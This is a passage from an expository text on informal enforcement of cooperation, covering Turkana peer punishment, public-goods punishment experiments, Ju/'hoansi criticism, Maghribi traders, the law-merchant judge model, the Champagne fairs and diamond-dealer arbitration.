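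The Turkana use rewards as well as punishment. The review *Intergroup conflict* describes further work by Mathew on how they build a raiding coalition by promising reluctant men an attractive share of the spoils. A man who joins for the cattle may still want to run when the fighting begins, so the promise probably helps recruit him and the threat of punishment helps keep him from deserting.

### Why age-mates bother to punish

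A beating takes effort and may make an enemy, so the age-mates face the second-order free-rider problem. To see how the Turkana deal with it, Mathew told adults stories about an imaginary warrior who saw another man act as a coward. In some versions the warrior punished the coward properly, and in others he did nothing, punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. She then asked listeners whether the warrior had done wrong, and whether they would criticise him, punish him or refuse to help him.

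Listeners disapproved much more of a warrior who did nothing than of one who punished properly. They disapproved even more of excessive or mistaken punishment. They were also more likely to condemn a man who punished alone without consulting anyone, or who did not belong to the group responsible for punishing. When the coward hit back, they judged him more harshly if he had deserved his punishment than if he had not. Mathew found a similar pattern in stories about adultery, where the wronged husband's clan may beat the offender and seize his animals.

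These attitudes give an age-mate a reason to take part in the punishment and limit what he may do. They also avoid the endless regress of punishers in Axelrod's solution. If people see refusing to help beat a deserter as the same kind of fault as refusing to fight, they can disapprove of both in the same way.

Acting together also reduces each punisher's loss. Suppose again that a punishment takes 5 from whoever carries it out and brings each member a gain of 1. A lone punisher ends up 4 behind, but ten age-mates who share the loss give up 0.5 each and end up 0.5 ahead. Each would still do slightly better by staying away while the other nine acted, but mild disapproval is enough to outweigh that temptation. A man facing ten of his peers is also less likely to fight back. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*,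 objected that models of the evolution of cooperation usually had people punish without coordination, whereas real people often gang up on a free-rider when it is worthwhile. Mathew doubted that smaller losses fully explain why the Turkana punish together, since they regard a lone punisher as a wrongdoer rather than a hero.

However, she heard of no real case of Turkana directly punishing someone for failing to punish. She suggested that such failures may be rare or hard to notice, or that subtle consequences may be enough because joining a beating is a much smaller burden than facing an enemy. Both explanations are plausible, but her evidence concerns what people say about imaginary warriors. It shows that the attitudes exist, but not how much they affect what age-mates do when there is a real deserter to punish.

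### How far the obligation reaches

Turkana norms forbid a man to raid any of the nearly one million other Turkana, most of whom he will never meet, but encourage him to raid other peoples. Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, asked why the ban on raiding covers all Turkana but not other peoples. They tested the theory of cultural group selection, which holds that groups with more useful norms grow, attract migrants or are imitated, while other groups decline.

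In their example, one norm forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same norm, while another forbids stealing only from relatives. People who share the broader norm steal less from one another, so their population should do better in the long run. A person living under the narrower norm cannot gain by adopting the broader one alone, because his neighbours would still steal from him. If competition between such populations has shaped norms, people should feel obliged to cooperate about as far as their shared culture extends.

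Handley and Mathew surveyed members of nine clans from four herding peoples: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. To measure culture, they asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. For each statement and each pair of groups they calculated a number called F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between the groups:

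F<sub>ST</sub> = [w₁(p₁ − p)² + w₂(p₂ − p)²] / [p(1 − p)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who agree in each group, w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the combined sample, and p is the proportion who agree overall. If 80% of one group and 40% of an equally large group agree, p is 0.6 and F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. F<sub>ST</sub> is 0 when the same proportion of each group agrees, and 1 when everyone in one group agrees and everyone in the other disagrees.

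Averaged over the 49 statements, F<sub>ST</sub> ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between peoples. Participants then judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing animals. The stranger belonged to the character's own clan, another clan of the same people, or another people. The more the two groups differed culturally, the less often participants thought the character ought to cooperate. A rise in F<sub>ST</sub> from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would endorse cooperation. Differences in norms about raiding predicted the answers best.

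However, shared culture may not be the cause. Every pair of peoples in the study differed more in culture than any pair of clans or sections within one people, so the effect of shared norms is hard to separate from the effect of belonging to the same named people or of not being at war. Cultural difference was also strongly correlated with distance (0.93). Handley and Mathew replied that distance had no significant effect of its own and was least closely related to raiding norms, which mattered most. They also measured what people thought was right, which may differ from what they would do.

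The Rendille were an exception. They endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to other Rendille. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on friendship with the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggested that elders may have deliberately shaped norms to preserve that friendship. A strong common interest can evidently extend an obligation to people of another culture.

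Norms that hold one people together can do great harm overall. In the Kwatela area of Turkana, raids account for a fifth of all male deaths and half of deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, but the norms that reward raiding other peoples persist. The Turkana punish men who fail their own side but have no comparable way to punish the side that starts a raid.

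### Costly punishment in the laboratory

Economists have tried to isolate the willingness to punish in experiments without age-mates, reputations or future meetings. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) had 240 students play an anonymous game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or pay any number into a common project. Every unit paid in earned 0.4 units for each of the four players, so the group received 1.6 units in total but the contributor got back only 0.4.

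If all four players paid in everything, each ended up with 32 units. If three did so and the fourth kept his money, he ended up with 44 and the others with 24 each. In half of the rounds, players could then see what the others had paid and spend money to punish them. Each unit spent took three units from the target. If the three contributors each spent 3 units on punishing the free-rider, he would drop from 44 to 17 and they would each drop from 24 to 21.

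Nobody met the same player twice, so a punisher could not gain from the target's better behaviour later. But 84% of the players punished at least once, and in about three-quarters of all punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less. Contributions rose over the rounds when players could punish and fell when they could not. This suggests that many people will pay to punish a cheat even when only strangers will benefit.

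People sometimes punish those who cooperate, too. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 groups of players from cities around the world, keeping the same four players together for ten rounds. In Boston and several other cities, players mainly punished those who had contributed less than they had. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 18 of the 20 units in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

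Mathew suggested that people in societies with police and courts may punish cooperators because they no longer need good informal norms about punishing, and these norms decay. This may explain why city dwellers differ from the Turkana, but it does not explain why Athens differed from Boston. All of the cities had police and courts, and punishment of cooperators was more common where the rule of law was weaker.

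The rules of the experiments also affect the results. The review article *Punishment* notes that most experiments with good results prevent the target from retaliating. It also cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies in which the threat of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. The same analysis found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

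### Guala's objection

In *Reciprocity* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people pay to punish in such games, but denied that this explains cooperation elsewhere. He thought the experiments were sound on a narrow reading, as measures of people's motives, but that the wide reading, on which they reproduce the process that sustains cooperation in ordinary life, lacked field evidence.

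He argued that people outside the laboratory usually find ways to respond that involve less effort or risk. Hadza foragers in Tanzania commonly told one anthropologist that when someone in camp is lazy or stingy, "we move away from them." Among Chaldeans in Detroit, an immigrant community from Iraq, people openly criticize one another for small faults, such as not recycling, but respond to serious ones with gossip. Gossip can ruin offenders' reputations, and they may never learn who spread it.

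Guala's most detailed example comes from Colin Turnbull's study of the Mbuti, who hunt with nets in the forests of central Congo. A hunter named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal that fled. The others mocked him on the way home, then called a meeting. When he claimed that he deserved a better place because he was a chief, another headman quietly invited him to leave if he was too important to live as their equal. Cephu's three or four families were too few to hunt on their own, so he apologised. The others searched his family's huts and took all their meat. Later one of them brought him food, and he rejoined the group that evening.

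The people who punished Cephu for his offence lost almost nothing and gained a meal, whereas a punisher in a laboratory experiment gives up his own money to destroy someone else's. The threat of exclusion from the hunt worked on Cephu because he depended on the hunt, as Hechter's theory would predict.

Guala also argued that uncoordinated violence is more likely to start a feud than to uphold a norm. In the few experiments that let people retaliate against their punishers, they avenged about a quarter of the punishments, and punishment no longer increased cooperation. Small societies without a central authority may therefore have too much private revenge, even though the second-order free-rider problem implies they would have too little punishment.

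### Criticism and mockery among the Ju/'hoansi

The fullest record of everyday sanctions comes from the Ju/'hoansi, a people of Botswana and Namibia who lived mainly by hunting and gathering until the late twentieth century. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Polly Wiessner (2005) analysed 308 conversations she noted in 1974 and in 1996–97. People criticised someone for breaking a norm in 171 of them (56%) and praised someone in only 22. Wiessner thought praise was rare because it threatened equality, since thanking a man for sharing meat implies that he had a choice.

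Plain complaint made up 41% of the cases of criticism, harsh criticism 35%, and mockery, joking or mime 22%. Only 2% led to violence. The offender was usually present or within earshot. At night, somebody might shout a complaint loud enough to be heard at every hearth in the camp. People often began with jokes and became harsher if the offender did not change. They repeatedly mocked one man for acting like a big shot, then criticized him harshly for several days. He then slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat widely.

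Men and women of every age and standing criticised offenders. This spread the burden of punishing, although people who criticised too often or too harshly were given a name meaning "a sharp or biting thing". Groups of three or more delivered 128 of the 171 criticisms, including most of the harsh ones. Everyone present took part in only about a third of these group criticisms. Some held back because they disagreed or wanted to protect a relationship. Their restraint left the offender with enough friends to stay in camp, which mattered because a group of 20 to 40 people could not spare many members.

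Talk often had little visible effect. In 39% of cases the offender heard the message and did nothing that Wiessner could see, and she estimated that only a third of those complaints led to any change. In another 13% the offender made amends or considered doing so. That third and the 13% together make up about 44 of the 171 cases, or roughly a quarter, although some offenders may also have changed their behaviour later after a group turned against them. Criticism may also deter other people, but a record of each offender's response cannot show this.

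The Ju/'hoansi seldom criticised free-riders in the economic sense. Only 5 of the 235 complaints that Wiessner classified were about people who worked too little, although every camp had members who produced much less than others. Lazy or stingy people were held in low regard and had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. Nobody had to organise this penalty, because each person imposed it by preferring someone else.

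Wiessner and Guala drew different conclusions from this record. Wiessner counted harm to the punishers in about 8% of cases and saw some support for the idea that people will accept losses to uphold norms. Guala objected that she had included broken friendships and the loss of a group member, and he put the material loss at or near zero. His definition of loss seems too narrow for people who rely on one another for food, since a Ju/'hoan who falls out with a good hunter may go without meat. Wiessner also noted that serious criticism sometimes had material consequences for both sides. But Guala is right that few of these people took a large and certain loss to punish someone.

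According to the website Peaceful Societies, Wiessner concluded that alcohol and rapid social change had weakened verbal punishment so much that the Ju/'hoansi could no longer control some offenders. Homicides rose sharply between 1993 and 2003, and she thought that leadership councils with government support might have to take over.

### Does the Turkana case answer Guala?

In *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, the economist Marco Casari (2012) replied that field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably plays a part outside the laboratory too. Guala's response, *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012), agreed that the motives exist but stressed that nobody had rigorously measured the costs and benefits of punishing in the field. Without such measurements, the same beating can be interpreted as a sacrifice for the group or as a sensible precaution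 by men who will need a reliable companion.

The Turkana evidence answers part of Guala's objection. It shows that a society without a central authority can use severe physical punishment, not only mockery and avoidance, to support cooperation among several hundred people. But Guala's main target was costly punishment by individuals acting separately, which the Turkana condemn. They wait for agreement and then punish as a group, which is how he thought successful communities limit the burden of punishing and the danger of revenge.

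Broader surveys suggest that punishment by outsiders to a dispute is common. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded nearly 4,000 passages by ethnographers on 60 mostly non-industrial societies. They found punishment by third parties in about 94% of the societies and retaliation by victims in about 67%. But their definition of punishment included gossip and ridicule, and they counted formal institutions as third parties. Their results show that outsiders often get involved, but give little evidence of whether they lose anything by it. Outsiders can also help without punishing. Among the Mentawai of Indonesia, people often call in a shaman or an elder to mediate, and the penalties seem to do more to repair relations between the two sides than to uphold a general rule.

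A group may also do better if some members specialise in punishing. In an experiment by Gross, Méder and colleagues (*Building the Leviathan*, 2016), players who punished separately failed to stop free-riding. When players could transfer their power to punish, those who cooperated but did not want to punish gave it to members who would use it for the group. This created a central punisher by consent, and cooperation lasted.

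Paying specialists to punish may undermine cooperation. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties earned money by punishing, the people they punished later contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argued that payment leaves the target unable to tell whether the punisher is defending a norm or earning a fee. Participants did not foresee this effect and chose to reward severe punishment, even though doing so left their own groups worse off.

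## Medieval traders and judges who could not compel

Hundreds of men see a Turkana raider run away, but a medieval merchant who shipped pepper to an agent in another port could not see what the agent did with it. The agent could sell it well and report a poor price, let it spoil, or disappear with the money. To trade over long distances without travelling with every cargo, merchants needed agents who would stay honest.

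Much of the evidence on how they managed comes from the Geniza, the storeroom of a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The congregation put old papers there because they might contain the name of God. The papers include hundreds of letters by the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of North African origin who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, the economic historian Avner Greif (1993) argued that these traders formed a "coalition" whose members shared news about agents, so that an agent who cheated one of them could expect no more work from any of them.

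### Why nobody hired a cheat

Suppose an agent could earn 10 per voyage in other work, and stealing a cargo would bring him 60 on top of his pay. He expects to make twenty more voyages, about five for each merchant, since bankruptcy or a shift in trade eventually ends most arrangements. For simplicity, money earned later counts as much as money earned now.

If every merchant refuses to hire a thief, an agent who steals loses his premium, the pay he would have earned above 10, on all twenty voyages. A premium of just over 3 per voyage is then enough to keep him honest, because twenty of them add up to more than the 60 he would gain by stealing. If only the robbed merchant refuses to hire him, and he finds a new employer after missing two voyages, he loses two premiums. Each premium would then have to exceed 30, which few cargoes could cover.

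In Greif's model, even a merchant whom the thief never robbed turns him away, because an agent with a clean name is cheaper to employ. All agents are equally ready to steal, but a known thief has less to lose. Nobody else will hire him once his present job ends, so he risks only about five voyages' premium by stealing again. To keep him honest, a new employer would have to pay him 12 extra per voyage, compared with 3 for an agent with a clean name. Nobody has to punish merchants who hire thieves, so this part of the second-order free-rider problem disappears.

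A thief is expensive to employ only because merchants expect one another to refuse him, which leaves him with less to lose by stealing again. If merchants expect others to hire thieves freely, a thief has as much to lose as anyone, and avoiding him brings no advantage. Either expectation can persist, as in Bicchieri's coordination game. Greif thought that the Maghribis expected others to refuse thieves, while the Genoese traders of the twelfth century did not and relied more on courts.

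Traders also need a reason to pass on news. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) suggested that a cheated merchant could make his complaint public to press the agent for compensation. Agents who knew others would discuss their conduct had reason to name witnesses and explain poor results. About 15% of the letters' content concerns other traders' behaviour.

The premium could take forms other than a wage. In about three-quarters of the Maghribis' agency relations, two traders sold goods for each other without pay, an arrangement historians call formal friendship. A trader who cheated could lose the free services of his friends in other ports, and traders who owed him money could withhold it. These potential losses made established merchants safer to employ than men with nothing invested. Greif found that 71% of the traders who appear repeatedly in the letters were both merchants and agents.

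### A judge with a register

A coalition like this works only if news reaches the people who need it. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked what could replace such a coalition once there were too many traders for each to know the others' reputations. They were thinking of the medieval "law merchant", commercial rules applied by judges who often came from the merchants' own ranks, and of the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France.

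The model begins with a single deal between two traders. Suppose each gains 1 if both are honest and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gains 3 and the other loses 2. In a single deal, each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Repeated dealing can change this. Let δ (delta) be the value today of receiving 1 at the next deal. It is close to 1 when deals follow quickly and close to 0 when they are rare. Suppose a trader who cheats must let his next partner cheat him, and then everyone returns to honest trade. Cheating brings 3 now and a loss of 2 at the next deal, which is worth 3 − 2δ today. Honesty brings 1 at each of the two deals, which is worth 1 + δ. Honesty is at least as good if δ is 2/3 or more. With these numbers, the offender also needs a δ of at least 2/3 to accept his punishment instead of putting it off.

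More generally, if a cheat gains α (alpha) and his victim loses β (beta), δ must be at least both β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). Milgrom and colleagues proved that this is enough to keep traders honest even if they change partners every time. The next partner can punish the cheat on the victim's behalf, but only if he knows what the cheat did. If partners never meet again and know nothing of each other's past, cheating goes unpunished and everyone cheats.

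They then added a judge who keeps records but cannot seize goods or jail anyone. Each deal now has six stages:

1. Before trading, either party may pay Q to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. Either may complain to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he made a query first.
4. The judge, who in the basic model is honest and never mistaken, awards a sum J to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
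5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be much more if he has to turn distant land or goods into money.
6. The judge permanently records any refusal to pay.

Milgrom and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which no trader gains by departing alone. In theirs, traders with clean records make queries, deal honestly with one another, complain when cheated and pay any award against them. They refuse to trade with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. This is an equilibrium exactly when

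(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The left-hand side is the value of all future honest trade, which a cheat gives up if he refuses to pay. The award must not cost him more than that. It must cost him at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, or it will not deter him. It must also be worth at least C to the victim, or the victim will not complain.

Take α = 3 and δ = 0.8, with a query costing 0.2 and a complaint costing 1. Suppose half of any payment goes to waste, so that f(J) = 2J. Future trade is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the award must cost the cheat between 2 and 3.2. If the judge awards 1.25, which costs the cheat 2.5, each decision works out as follows:

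| Decision | Payoff from following the rule | Payoff from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a query | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0, since no honest trade follows |
| Deal honestly | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 3 − 0.2 − 2.5 = 0.3 |
| Complain when cheated | 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Pay the award | 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 | 0, since nobody trades with him again |

If traders are impatient, the cheat's decision to pay the award is the first to fail. With δ at 0.6, future trade is worth only 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so no cheat will pay 2.5 to keep it. The judge cannot solve this by reducing the award. If the award costs the cheat 1.2, the victim receives only 0.6, which is less than the cost of complaining, and the cheat still profits. In this example, δ must be at least about 0.71.

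Expensive queries also make cheating more tempting, because they reduce the profit from future trade. If δ is again 0.8 but a query costs 0.6, future trade is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, less than the 2 needed to deter cheating. The system fails once a query costs more than 0.5, even though a trader who could count on honest partners would still gain from paying 0.9.

The system can withstand a strong temptation to cheat when future trade is valuable enough. In the hardest example that Milgrom and colleagues gave, cheating brings seven times the honest profit, a query costs a third of that profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is wasted. Honest trade is still an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9.

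The boycott depends heavily on the rule that only those who made a query may complain. No later partner would know that a trader had skipped his query, so nobody could punish him for it. Under the rule, he makes the query to keep his own right to complain, and this helps enforce the boycott. The judge is paid from query fees, so he earns nothing extra by convicting anyone. This avoids the problem that Alam and Rai found with punishers who profit from punishing.

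A dishonest judge could threaten to invent an unpaid judgment against a trader unless the trader bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues showed that such threats can fail if traders expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand at every later deal. Those demands would take all of the trader's future profit, so he would do better to refuse, miss one deal and keep his future trade. The judge would then lose his fee and get no bribe. This result requires α to be no more than Q + (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), which is 3.4 in the example. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a trader who really had an unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it, and they did not solve that problem.

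States eventually took over the enforcement of commercial contracts. Milgrom and colleagues suggested that the main benefit was lower costs, because traders do not all have to check every partner when a court can seize a debtor's property. On this view, merchants could already enforce contracts without the state.

### Princes at the Champagne fairs

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, replied that the public authorities had enforced contracts at the fairs all along. The counts of Champagne held six fairs a year in four towns, which made an almost continuous market. The counts' ordinary courts heard visiting merchants' disputes. By the 1170s the counts had also appointed officials called fair-wardens. No later than the 1220s, the wardens were holding court throughout each fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate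 goods, impose fines and jail offenders. A merchant who lost could appeal to a higher court and, after France annexed the county in 1285, to the Parlement in Paris.

Merchants could often choose between courts, including those run by towns and religious houses. A priory in Provins had jurisdiction for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and its court was so popular with merchants that it usually sat until midnight on the seventh day. Edwards and Ogilvie suggested that this competition gave the courts a reason to judge fairly.

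These judges could compel, so the model does not accurately describe the fairs. Milgrom and colleagues had allowed for part of this. They wrote that a local lord might appoint the judges, and that merchants caught cheating at a fair went to jail. They added that merchants at the fairs did not have to make a query before each contract, because the organisers kept out anyone in bad standing. Their main claim was that nobody could seize a merchant's goods once he had gone home.

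The evidence on that claim is more mixed. Outside his own territory, the count often relied on the threat of exclusion from the fairs. In 1242–3, when Piacenzans robbed and kidnapped Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, he threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. Creditors could also use the courts of their own or the debtor's city. In 1292 a group of Florentines recovered a fair debt from a Venetian after their city put pressure on the Venetian court. But this could be slow, and a court in Cambrai did not settle a dispute over a debt from the 1213 Provins fair until 1230.

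A ban from the fairs carried the same penalty as in the model, the loss of future trade. But a ruler imposed the ban, and it could apply to a whole city as well as to the offender. Greif has argued that such collective reprisals gave each city's court a reason to deal fairly with its own defaulters. Edwards and Ogilvie rejected this explanation too and credited public courts. Their documents show that those courts existed and that foreign merchants used them, but not how many debtors paid because they feared a court rather than the loss of business.

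They also argued that the fairs declined because of the French crown's policies. In January 1297 royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. The crown had already arrested Italian merchants and released them for large payments. Tax receipts from five of the six fairs fell from about 8,400 livres in 1296 to 3,300 in 1298–9, and to less than 1,800 around 1310. This is good evidence that merchants needed a ruler who left them and their property alone. It is weaker evidence that they needed a ruler to enforce contracts, since arrests and confiscations would also have ruined a fair with purely private judges.

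The model remains influential. Masten and Prufer (2014) listed it among the prominent studies of how merchants governed their affairs without state enforcement, and Almendares (2025) reviewed it in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, for a series on classic and contemporary scholarship in law and economics. The model is best read as showing that a judge without force could sustain honest trade, given certain costs and enough patience, but it does not establish that one did so in Champagne.

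### Did the Maghribis rely on courts?

Edwards and Ogilvie also challenged Greif's account of the Maghribis. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they wrote that none of his examples showed that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents abroad. But they accepted that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally.

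Greif pointed out on his web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that their position had changed. In 2008 they called the legal system the Maghribis' main means of enforcing contracts. By 2012 they held that traders used the legal system as a last resort, but that the evidence was too thin to judge its relative importance. Greif said he had always accepted that the Maghribis went to court for various purposes. The two sides still disagree about whether fear of a court or fear of losing business kept agents honest.

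A case from around 1040 shows how hard it is to separate the two. Ya‘qūb ibn ‘Allān, a merchant in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yaḥyā of keeping the proceeds of a sale. After appealing to the Jewish court several times without result, he threatened to tell Jewish communities in east and west what Yaḥyā had done and to go to the Muslim court. Yaḥyā complained in a letter that people had become hostile and that debtors were withholding money.

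Edwards and Ogilvie argued that this hostility followed a separate legal claim, that the money belonged to the estate of Yaḥyā's father, and that the case shows a functioning legal system. Greif replied that the papers concern a single dispute and that the court had plainly failed to make Yaḥyā pay. Greif is right that the court was weak, but Ya‘qūb evidently thought a court was worth using, if only to give his complaint more weight.

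Another example, that of Khallūf ben Mūsā, is weaker evidence. Khallūf, a trader in Palermo, sold an associate's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with the associate, although no law required it. Greif thought he did this to protect his reputation with other traders, since he was planning to do less business with this associate. Edwards and Ogilvie thought he wanted to end the partnership smoothly, and noted that it ended in a lawsuit. Greif answered that the lawsuit came twelve years later and concerned accounts. Still, Khallūf could have acted for either reason, and the letters do not show which.

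Greif also counted cases and found at most four disputes over agency between Maghribis in all the sources his critics cited. The main published collection of Geniza documents has 745 items, of which 29 come from courts, and no more than six of these concern disputes with agents. In his 2008 rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, Greif objected that most of his critics' examples came from the estates of dead traders, which had to go through a legal procedure whether or not anyone had cheated.

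Edwards and Ogilvie replied that the surviving papers give a biased picture. Muslim courts kept records in Arabic script, and the synagogue had a religious reason to keep only papers in Hebrew letters. But the storeroom also contained many Arabic documents. Nahray ben Nissīm, the leading Maghribi trader of his time, used both Muslim and Jewish courts in matters such as estates, and Greif found no case in which he took an agent to either. This is more persuasive than the overall count because records survive of his dealings with both kinds of court.

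A small number of lawsuits is still weak evidence, because if agents feared the courts, they would behave well and few cases would arise. Greif made this point himself and looked at what the courts could do. The state authorised the Jewish court, but the judges were often traders, and they had trouble reaching anyone who left the country. They awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments, and contested cases could last for years. In 1085 one merchant was still trying to get an account from a partner who had avoided him for about a decade.

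The choice of contract is Greif's best evidence. The Maghribis could have used paid agents or other arrangements, but in most cases they chose formal friendship, which gave a merchant the least legal protection. People who expected to depend on a court would probably have chosen differently.

The Jewish court may have resembled the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model more closely than the fair-wardens did. It had little power to make anyone pay, but it registered agreements, helped define what counted as cheating and made misconduct public. The resemblance is imperfect, because a plaintiff could threaten to turn to the Muslim authorities, who could use force.

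Greif's comparison with Genoa is less secure. He calculated that Muslims made up less than 2% of the Maghribis' known agents and partners, whereas non-Genoese agents handled at least 18% of the value that the Genoese sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. These figures are not comparable, because the first counts only Muslims and the second counts all outsiders. He also cited a study of thousands of letters from a Genoese family archive in which no one told outsiders the details of a deal, but those letters date from the sixteenth century, long after the Maghribis. Genoa also had stronger commercial courts, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from traders' beliefs about one another.

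Other historians of the Geniza partly support Greif, at least in the passages he quotes in his own defence. Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman agreed that reputation protected a trader's future opportunities. Jessica Goldberg concluded that the merchants' community did much to enforce agency relations and that merchants seldom sought redress in court. But she thought that traders used "our associates" to mean Arab Jewish traders in general, a wider group than Greif's Maghribis, and that the Muslim authorities played an important part in promoting trade. Greif replied that his argument would hold for the wider group too.

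Goldberg also discussed Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Edwards and Ogilvie read one of his letters as saying that the accusation was made in a court of law. Greif pointed out that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. According to Goldberg, Abūn cleared his name but then had little success keeping or finding partners. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, even a guilty trader regains his standing as soon as he pays, because everyone consults the same register. The Maghribis had no such register, so the news that Abūn had been cleared had to spread by letter, as the accusation had.

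## Diamond dealers and private arbitration

Diamond dealers in New York keep a public register of offenders, which the Maghribis lacked. When a member of the Diamond Dealers Club ignores a ruling against him, the club posts his photograph on the wall of its trading hall and sends the news to diamond exchanges around the world.

The club is a bourse, an exchange where dealers meet to inspect, buy and sell stones. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Lisa Bernstein (1992) used the club's bylaws and interviews with dealers to describe how it worked when it had about 2,000 members. In *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, Barak Richman (2006) studied the same club and asked why dealers would obey it when they could disappear with someone else's diamonds.

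Dealers need to trust one another because they often sell on credit. A manufacturer may take rough stones and pay thirty or sixty days later, which is about how long he needs to cut them. To seal a deal, dealers shake hands and say *mazel u'broche* ("luck and blessing"). Public courts can do little for an unpaid seller, since a thief can hide the stones, leave the country and sell them almost anywhere. Even if the debtor stayed, a lawsuit in New York could take three years, and courts were reluctant to compensate the seller for deals he missed while he waited for his money.

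The temptation to steal is strongest for brokers, who carry other people's stones and may earn as little as 1 or 2% of a sale. At that rate, a broker would have to sell 50 to 100 parcels worth $100,000 each to earn the value of one.

### Joining the club

A dealer can apply after two years in the industry. He must answer any question the board of directors asks, and the club displays his photograph for ten days so that members can object. He then spends two years on probation, during which the board may end his membership for any reason. When Bernstein wrote, he paid $5,000 to join and $1,000 a year, and most years there was a waiting list because the hall lacked space. Members' relatives joined on easier terms.

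Membership gives a dealer a secure place to trade, news about prices and other dealers, and entry to every other bourse in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses. He also signs an agreement to bring any diamond dispute with another member to his bourse's arbitrators. If he sues instead, the bourse can fine or expel him, and the court will refuse to hear the case because the agreement binds him.

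### An unpaid debt

Suppose a member buys rough stones for $50,000 on sixty-day terms and does not pay. The seller goes to the Floor Committee, elected members who are available during trading hours. If the facts are clear, the committee can bar the buyer from the hall for up to twenty days and fine him up to $1,000. But this buyer says the seller misdescribed the stones, so the committee refers the case to arbitration.

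The seller files a written complaint and pays a small fee. Both men must attend a conciliation meeting before arbitration, and the panel may refund the fee if they settle. About 150 disputes a year reached the club, and dealers settled at least four in five of them at this stage. Many preferred to settle because they found the arbitrators hard to predict and suspected them of splitting the difference.

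If these two fail to agree, a panel of fellow members hears the case, even if the buyer stays away. The arbitrators apply trade customs rather than New York contract law. They must decide within ten days of the hearing and do not give reasons. They can add punitive damages or a gift to charity. They once ordered a dealer who had falsely accused another of theft to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. The buyer can appeal to five other arbitrators, but only if he pays three times the original fee and deposits the award or security for it.

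If the losing dealer pays promptly, the club officially keeps the case secret. If he has not paid after ten working days, it posts the decision and his photograph in the hall and informs the other bourses, which have all promised to enforce each other's awards as far as local law allows. Most dealers often trade abroad, so he may lose suppliers and customers in several countries. The arbitrators can also suspend or expel him. They suspend members more often, because an expelled member may feel he has nothing to lose by fighting the club in court.

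If a member cannot pay his debts, the club requires him to hand over his assets for distribution to his creditors. He must also arrange to repay his debts in full over a period he can afford, whereas a public bankruptcy court can cancel them. The club automatically suspends any member who files for bankruptcy in a public court.

### Family and synagogue

These penalties mean little to someone who is leaving the diamond trade for good. Richman therefore looked for other reasons dealers stay honest, and found different ones for two groups.

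Most buyers and sellers belong to family firms. A young dealer inherits the reputation of the relative who trained him, and that relative at first promises to cover any losses the young dealer causes. Family ties also discourage a dealer who is about to retire from cheating on his last deal, because he would damage the prospects of every relative who relies on his reputation.

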